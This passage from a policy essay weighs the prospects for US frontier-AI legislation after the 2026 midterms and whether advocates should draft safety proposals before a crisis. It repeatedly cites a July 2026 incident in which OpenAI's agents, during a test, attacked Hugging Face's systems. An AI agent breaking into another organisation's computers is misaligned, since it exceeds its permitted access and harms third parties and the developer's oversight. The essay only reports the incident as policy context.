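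Several of the positions with the power to stop a bill will change hands in January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, a Democrat, is due to replace Johnson as speaker, and Cantwell is in line to take over Cruz's committee. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, won a seat in the House. Trump remains president until January 2029.

The change of power has already made the FRONTIER Act less ready. Its terms on state law were a compromise between Obernolte, a Republican who wanted to override those laws, and Trahan, a Democrat who accepted this. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't signed on and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The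 new version would probably appeal to more Democrats, but losing its Republican author would make it harder to win the Republican votes it needs.

Democrats don't agree among themselves either. The National Law Review finds that their proposals range from standards written by an existing federal institute to charters for AI companies like the ones banks need. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "superintelligence", which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities or could dominate people. Under Carter, Democrats had larger majorities than these and still failed to agree on national health insurance.

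They may also compete over who writes the bill. Jeffries hadn't ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. Democrats hadn't settled that question by early December.

### What the veto and the filibuster mean for 2027

The new majorities can pass a bill through the House without Republican votes, but will need some to end debate in the Senate or override a veto. The table assumes that every member votes and Democrats stay united.

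| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Winning over four Republican senators seems feasible, since Hawley and Kennedy already have AI bills. Winning over eleven would mean persuading a quarter of the party's senators to vote against their own president. Wiblin thinks that is pretty hard at present levels of concern, unless Democrats weaken the rules until they are no longer especially useful.

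Some measures might still get that many votes. Wiblin suggests strengthening chip export controls and making developers protect their models from theft by China. He is less sure about incident reporting, kill switches and whistleblower protections, but sees signs of support for those too.

Another route is to add a provision to a bill that the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill or one that funds the government. Wiblin would use this route to get more money for the government's AI testing centre. But Congress has repeatedly kept disputed AI provisions out of such bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Inside Privacy. That December negotiators kept a similar provision out of the defence bill. They also dropped a rule that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese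 ones, as Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) explains. Both parties' leaders want the defence bill to pass, so they tend to remove anything that might delay it.

Chip controls had a better chance a year later. In November 2026 a scandal over Nvidia's links to China drew attention to how the administration had approved chip sales. Legislators already had at least four bills on the subject, and they circulated revised language from these to add to the defence bill. Johnson and Jeffries both supported including restrictions. This was a separate problem window, and it fit Kingdon's theory more closely than the summer's did because it combined prepared bills, a sudden event and leaders in both parties who were willing to act. As of early December it was unclear what the final defence bill would contain.

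Congress can also act without the president's signature. Committees can hold hearings and demand documents, and the Senate can reject nominees for jobs that involve AI. Senior House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Those reports could provide evidence for a later bill, but for now they depend on the companies' cooperation.

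### The case for a narrow law

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that only restrained legislation is likely to survive a veto. It also prefers a narrow law in principle, because a government that can easily shut down a dangerous model can also shut down one whose answers it dislikes. In June the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from the public, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. Cato wants a clear numerical threshold for action, a single responsible agency, and a judge who hears the government's case before any shutdown.

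Anthropic's draft fits much of that description, but its critics point to possible drawbacks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm from leaving it available. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. A court can hear an urgent case quickly, but the government would first have to learn of the attack and gather evidence that more than 50 people or $1 billion was at risk, which it might well have failed to prove in July.

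Hashim also worries that a weak federal law could close the policy window and keep a stronger law from passing. The risk is greatest if the law also overrides state rules, since California, New York and Illinois would then be less able to make up for what Congress left out. A narrow law that left state rules in place would do less damage if it proved too weak. Cato, however, considers it urgent to override some state laws.

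Disclosure, incident reporting and outside audits look like the most promising provisions for a narrow bill. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Illinois has enacted all three measures. Trump might still veto such a bill, but it would require little of companies that have already agreed to voluntary audits in the White House accord.

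Liability is another possibility. Cato notes that a company is normally responsible when its employees cause harm while doing their jobs, but not when an AI agent does, so existing law may not cover agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Trahan's CLAIM Act would address that gap. It wouldn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, which might make it easier for some Republicans to accept. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the threat of one does much less to prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

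## The case for and against preparing AI safety proposals in advance

Congress had at least six proposals for regulating frontier AI in 2026 and enacted none of them. Many people who work on AI safety still want to prepare more proposals before the next crisis. Others doubt that the right kind of crisis will come, that a lack of proposals is the problem, or that a draft written now will still make sense when someone wants it.

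### What proponents want ready

*AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) was an early attempt to apply Kingdon's theory to AI risk. Perry and Uuk criticized researchers for writing a lot about what governments should do but very little about how policy gets made. Only states can deal with some dangers, such as an arms race, so progress on those dangers depends on policy windows. Perry and Uuk asked how many such windows advocates would get. They also thought the order of proposals mattered, since starting with an advisory body, for example, could make later measures easier to pass.

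In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to treaties. They think rivalry between the United States and China makes a binding agreement close to impossible for now, but that a serious crisis could make governments want one. Because negotiators would then have little time, they propose that states draft "off-the-shelf" treaties in advance. States would settle the scope, main obligations and technical language early, and leave the hardest questions about enforcement and cost for later. Each draft would have separate modules, so that after an AI-driven market crash, for example, governments could take up the finance module.

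The paper also recommends agreeing on triggers, which are conditions that automatically bring emergency powers into force. A government might then be able to demand data from a developer or temporarily restrict its operations, subject to court review. The choice of trigger matters a lot. If the trigger had been an AI agent breaking into another organisation's computers, officials could have demanded OpenAI's records on 20 July 2026, when the company found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A trigger of fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage would have given them no new powers.

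Wilkinson and colleagues draw these lessons from three earlier crises. They argue that governments responded well to the 2008 financial crisis because it hurt all the major powers, the facts were clear, and institutions with enough expertise and authority already existed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments disagreed about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines, and built little that would help next time. Three cases can't show which condition matters most, but they suggest a limit to off-the-shelf treaties, because a draft can't create a shared sense of danger. The attack on Hugging Face created little sense of shared danger among governments, since one company's agents had attacked another company.

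For Congress, gabsherm thinks a draft's text matters less than who has already seen it. Legislators tend to trust their own staff before outside experts, so advocates should get to know those staff years in advance. Their drafts should be short enough to serve as a starting point for bargaining. If a two-page draft gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, opponents may ask for a week instead of questioning whether developers should report at all. gabsherm would also circulate a clear description of the problem before industry supplies its own. According to the post, more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists work on AI.

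gabsherm presents all this as a hypothesis to test, and notes that the crisis laws used to support it came out of relationships inside government. That is a serious gap. A Treasury official or a sitting senator can put a draft in front of Congress in a way that a charity can't, so the success of insiders is weak evidence about the chances of outsiders.

Some advocates want organisations to plan their own actions as well as draft proposals. Each organisation would write a checklist for each of the one to three crises it considers most likely, and update the checklists twice a year. The one for a major cyberattack might set out who phones which committee's staff in the first hour, which expert checks whether AI was involved, and which one-page summary goes to reporters. Writing a checklist can also expose gaps, such as an important committee where the organisation has no contacts. The organisation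 will often guess the wrong crisis, but a call list made for a cyberattack would still be mostly usable after a chemical attack.

Another suggestion is for researchers to turn their papers into draft statutes. A paper can recommend that "the government" keep track of advanced AI chips, but a bill has to name a department, describe the reports that chip owners must file, and set a penalty for not filing them. Working out these details would expose mistakes such as giving the job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which isn't a regulator.

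### Whether a useful crisis will come

Much of this planning assumes that a crisis will create demand for the plans. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives four reasons to doubt this: the shock may not come, people may not connect it with AI, it may raise the wrong issue, and it may fix everyone's positions before a more relevant shock arrives. He wrote before the attack on Hugging Face, so the events of 2026 partly test his argument.

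Leicht thinks safeguards may stop most small-scale misuse of AI. The first visible harm could then come from a determined group capable of doing great damage, with no milder incident beforehand as a warning. Near misses, such as a model giving almost correct instructions for laboratory work on a pathogen, rarely make national news. Job losses might also build up gradually, with consulting and software firms hiring slightly fewer graduates each year, and no single month might be bad enough to make headlines.

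A moderate and widely reported shock came in July 2026, which counts against the strongest version of this worry. But the attack happened during a developer's own test, so it isn't evidence about how well safeguards stop criminals. Leicht may also be right that modest harm has modest political effects, although Congress had other reasons for not passing a law. A better reply is that advocates don't have to rely on a crisis, because elections also open policy windows and Congress writes a defence bill every year. A draft that a new committee chair could also use is therefore less of a gamble than one that only makes sense after a disaster.

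Even a large shock may lead to the wrong response if people don't realise AI was involved. A cyberattack on hospitals planned with AI can look like the work of an unusually skilled gang. Ministers might then order hospitals to buy better firewalls and do nothing about the model that helped the attackers. Leicht expects the same problem with an engineered pathogen, since serious discussion of whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory began only years after the pandemic. He recommends investing much more in the ability to identify AI's role before the policy window closes.

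OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents within days, but that case was unusually easy because OpenAI controlled the agents and published a report on what they had done. A gang using a stolen model would try to hide its involvement, and investigators might need months to work out which model it had used, or whether it had used one at all.

There is better evidence from 2026 for Leicht's worry about the wrong issue. He predicted that a scandal over fake videos or a wave of job losses could bring other groups, such as trade unions, to the front of the debate and push frontier AI specialists aside. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters linked to data centres, and the safety of children who use chatbots. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal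 permits and protecting electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act at the time.

Leicht proposes forming alliances with unions and other campaigners before one of their issues takes over. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, would also look for measures that reduce AI risks and serve another goal politicians already have. For example, a government institute that tests AI models can warn ministers about dangerous abilities and help them spot technologies that might raise economic growth. She insists that the second benefit be genuine and warns against introducing safety policies under false pretences.

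This works only up to a point. Audits of frontier models don't fit naturally in a bill about electricity prices, and an alliance with many goals may use its policy window for goals other than AI safety.

Leicht uses the Maginot Line to explain why the first shock may count most. Early alarm about Germany led France to build these border fortifications, which proved to be the wrong defence when German forces went around them in 1940. Legislators might likewise form their first views on AI after a scandal over fake videos. They would then already have a position, and perhaps a law, when a more dangerous incident occurred.

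Positions have changed more than this suggests. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements two years later, though it may have hoped to head off stricter rules. The November election also replaced many of the people whose positions mattered. But if Leicht is right about the first shock, advocates have more reason to prepare early, because legislative staff will need a good answer the first time their boss asks what to think about AI. Advocates would also have to choose their proposals more carefully, since they couldn't count on a second chance.

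### Whether political will is the real shortage

Other critics think advocates already have plenty of proposals but too few politicians who want them. For example, biosecurity specialists have recommended for years that Congress require companies that make DNA to order to check whether a customer is buying part of a dangerous virus. Many of the companies support this, but by the summer of 2026 it still wasn't law. These critics would move money and people from research to meeting with politicians.

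The federal record in 2026 mostly supports them. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation. In December, AP expected Democrats to struggle even after winning both chambers.

Still, political interest can change much faster than specialists can work out a proposal. Whittlestone recalls that Britain held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023. By early 2025 the series had become the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Interest might return just as quickly after an incident or a change of government. She therefore recommends that some people try to build political interest while others prepare regulations that politicians won't consider today.

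Some preparation can also make agreement easier. Months of quiet discussion between the senators' staff, with a few compromise clauses worked out in advance, might have rescued the Senate talks in September, though another complete bill from an advocacy group probably would not have. This is a guess, because the senators may have disagreed on principle rather than because they lacked a good clause. But it suggests that advocates should spend less time writing new bills and more time finding out which versions each side could accept.

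Political will also varies from place to place. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. They think states may move faster than Congress. A ready text probably also helps more in the states than in Congress, provided that Congress doesn't override the state's law.

The critics are probably right that some organisations put too much of their effort into research and too little into lobbying. An organisation with ten researchers and nobody who regularly meets legislators should hire someone to do that before it commissions another paper. But if it stopped research altogether, its new lobbyist might get a meeting with an interested senator and have no workable proposal to offer.

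### Whether drafts go out of date

Perry and Uuk cite a finding by Guihot and colleagues that attempts to future-proof laws tend to fail. There are already some examples in AI policy. The EU's 2021 draft AI Act classified systems by intended purpose, which worked poorly for general-purpose models. Rules that apply only when a developer releases a model would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act when it was only about four months old, partly to cover AI that builds other AI.

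Technical details are especially likely to go out of date. A threshold based on training computation, like California's, can miss a dangerous model if developers learn to get the same abilities with less computation. Audit procedures may also go out of date. Nat Purser, whose institute supports audits of all frontier developers, told AP that it was getting harder to understand why models do what they do. A procedure that relies on explaining a model's decisions might stop working within a year as new models come out.

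Broad duties seem to last longer. SB 1047's safety plans, audits, incident reports and shutdown duty all reappeared in federal proposals two years later. The bill would probably also have required OpenAI to report the July attack, because it covered models that act on their own in ways that raise the risk of critical harm. But two years is a short time, and later drafters may have borrowed these duties because they were familiar, so their reappearance doesn't prove that they were still the right ones.

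To keep a draft from becoming obsolete, Wilkinson and colleagues would set its scope and purpose firmly but make its details easy to amend. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recommends starting with process regulations, which help governments and researchers identify and study risks, because the right substantive rules are still uncertain. For example, a substantive rule might ban a model that scores above a certain level on a test of hacking ability, while a process rule might require developers to report the results of their most demanding tests, whatever those tests are. If hacking became less of a worry than biological weapons, the substantive rule would need an amendment, but the process rule might still apply as written.

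A drawback of flexible drafts is that somebody has to fill in the details later. A law might leave them to a federal agency, which could be short of staff or hostile to the law's purpose. The American AI Safety Institute has already changed its name twice, and WilmerHale expects legislators to ask how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its independence. A vague draft is also a weaker starting point for bargaining. If it tells developers to report incidents "promptly", opponents can accept the word and later argue that it allows them a month.

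### A rough estimate of the gain

Each of these objections affects a different part of the expected benefit, and a simple formula can combine them:

gain = *p* × *s* × (*r* − *u*) × *d* − *c*

- *p* is the chance that a relevant policy window opens.
- *s* is the chance that the draft is still apt when it does.
- *r* is the chance that the proposal becomes law in that window if its supporters have prepared it.
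- *u* is the chance that an equivalent law passes without their preparation.
- *d* is the value of the law.
- *c* is the cost of preparing the proposal, in the same units as *d*.

Leicht's doubts about a useful crisis mostly concern *p*, and a shortage of political will lowers *r*. As an invented example, suppose *p* is 0.6, *s* is 0.5, *r* is 0.25, *u* is 0.10 and *d* is 1. The gain before cost is 0.6 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.10) × 1 = 0.045, or 4.5% of the value of the law. If other people would probably supply something similar, raising *u* to 0.20, the gain falls to 0.015, or 1.5%.

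A small change in *u* therefore cuts the benefit by two-thirds, although the proposal is just as likely to become law. Its supporters might celebrate in both cases, because they can see that their bill passed but not what would have passed without it.

Nobody knows the real values. The nearest figures come from state legislatures, where about 21% of copied bills and 16% of gun bills succeeded. If having a text ready explained that whole difference, *r* − *u* would be 0.05, as in the less favourable example.

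Even a small gain may justify the expense. If a law would be worth $1 billion to society, 1.5% of that is $15 million, much more than it should cost to write a bill and brief committee staff. But the same reasoning would justify almost any political project with a slight chance of a huge benefit. The formula is more useful for comparing one proposal with another, or a month of drafting with a month of meeting senators.

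It also leaves out improvements to a law that would pass anyway, although past crisis laws suggest that preparation often shapes the details. Suppose a law passes 25% of the time with or without preparation. Without preparation, that 25% includes a 15% chance of a rushed version worth 0.6 instead of 1. Preparation then gains 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.018 without making the law more likely to pass.

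### Adding the harm from an outdated draft

An outdated draft can do harm if legislators enact it anyway. Suppose a bill requires developers to let the government test each model for a month before release. By the time a policy window opens, the worst incidents come from agents that developers use internally and never release. Congress is in a hurry and passes the bill because it is ready. The new law delays releases but doesn't cover the internal agents, and legislators think they have solved the problem.

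The formula needs another term for this:

gain = *p* × [*s* × (*r* − *u*) × *d* − (1 − *s*) × *m* × *h*] − *c*

Here *m* is the extra chance that an outdated draft becomes law because its supporters had prepared it, and *h* is the harm that law would do. The table uses the earlier numbers and sets *m* at 0.05 and *h* at 1. All of these values are invented. In the last row, greater political will doubles *r*, *u* and *m*.

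| Case | Benefit | Harm | Gain before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Others would probably supply the law (*u* = 0.20) | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Supporters keep the draft up to date (*s* = 0.8) | 0.072 | 0.006 | 0.066 |
| Politicians are keener to act (*r* = 0.50, *u* = 0.20, *m* = 0.10) | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.060 |

When others would probably supply a similar law anyway, the possible harm cancels the whole benefit. Updating the draft makes a good law more likely and a bad one less likely. In this example, a group would do better to revise its existing bill every year than to write a second bill with the same weaknesses and update neither.

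The last row supports both sides of the argument about political will, because politicians who are more eager to act make preparation more valuable but also make a bad draft easier to pass. If nobody in power wants to act, *r* and *u* are both close to zero and preparation achieves almost nothing.

A group can also reduce the harm by putting an expiry date in the bill, as Congress did with some of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers, though a good law might then lapse too. It could also ask an outsider to check each year whether the draft still makes sense. People who have spent three years on a bill are badly placed to judge that, much like the instrument constituencies that promote one tool for every problem.

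### Which proposals deserve early work

On this reasoning, early work is most valuable for a proposal that suits several kinds of policy window, remains suitable as models change, and would be hard for anyone else to produce in time. The proposal also needs some chance of being enacted, and ideally would do little damage if it turned out to be wrong. The table gives rough judgements of five examples against these criteria.

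| Proposal | Windows it suits | Likely to stay apt? | Would others supply it in time? | Harm if out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government team that traces AI's part in attacks and accidents | Most incidents, and annual budgets | Yes, if it keeps its skills current | Probably not | Small |
| Emergency powers with agreed triggers and court review | Serious incidents | The procedure, more than the triggers | Only in a hurried form | Large |
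| Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Incidents and elections | Mostly | Yes, in several versions | Moderate |
| A ban on training above a fixed amount of computation | Severe incidents | Doubtful | Yes, because the basic text is short | Large |
| A treaty on unacceptable uses of AI | Crises that hurt several major powers | The main duties, more than the details | No, because talks take years | Moderate |

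The tracing team looks like the best candidate. It would address Leicht's worry about incidents that nobody connects with AI, and it would help both people who want strict rules and people who want to know whether rules are necessary. Congress could pay for it through an ordinary budget. But investigators can't learn this work in the week after an attack, so somebody has to plan the team, and preferably hire it, before an attack happens.

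The team would be the kind of institution that Leicht, in 2024, preferred to early regulation. A new president could redirect it, as happened with the AI Safety Institute. A law that set its duties would offer some protection, but Congress could still cut its budget.

Emergency powers are riskier but hard to design well at short notice. Someone has to decide what evidence the government needs, how quickly a court must hear the case, and what happens to hospitals that depend on a suspended model. The Trump administration has already used export controls against Anthropic's models, so without emergency powers that have agreed limits, officials may use whatever existing law they can find.

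For safety plans, audits and incident reports, *u* is now high. Congress has several versions, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that other states can copy. Another complete bill would add little. Working out the details that still divide legislators, such as who licenses auditors, would help more. Briefing staff in states where political control has just changed would also help, since they may not know which version suits their state.

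It makes little sense to draft a fixed limit on training computation in detail now. The right number will probably change, and lawyers could write a basic ban on exceeding it in a few days if legislators wanted one. Researchers could more usefully study how to check whether developers were complying, because lawyers could not produce a reliable method quickly, even in a crisis.

A treaty is the least likely of the five to pass soon. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models, and that the United States sees no reason to sign an agreement that limits its industry. But nobody could negotiate a detailed treaty from scratch in the weeks after a disaster. The seven years of talks behind the amendment on coolant gases suggest that diplomats should start with informal discussions and draft a polished text later. They could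 begin with a narrow subject, such as AI systems that help people make biological weapons, and find out which inspections each government might accept.
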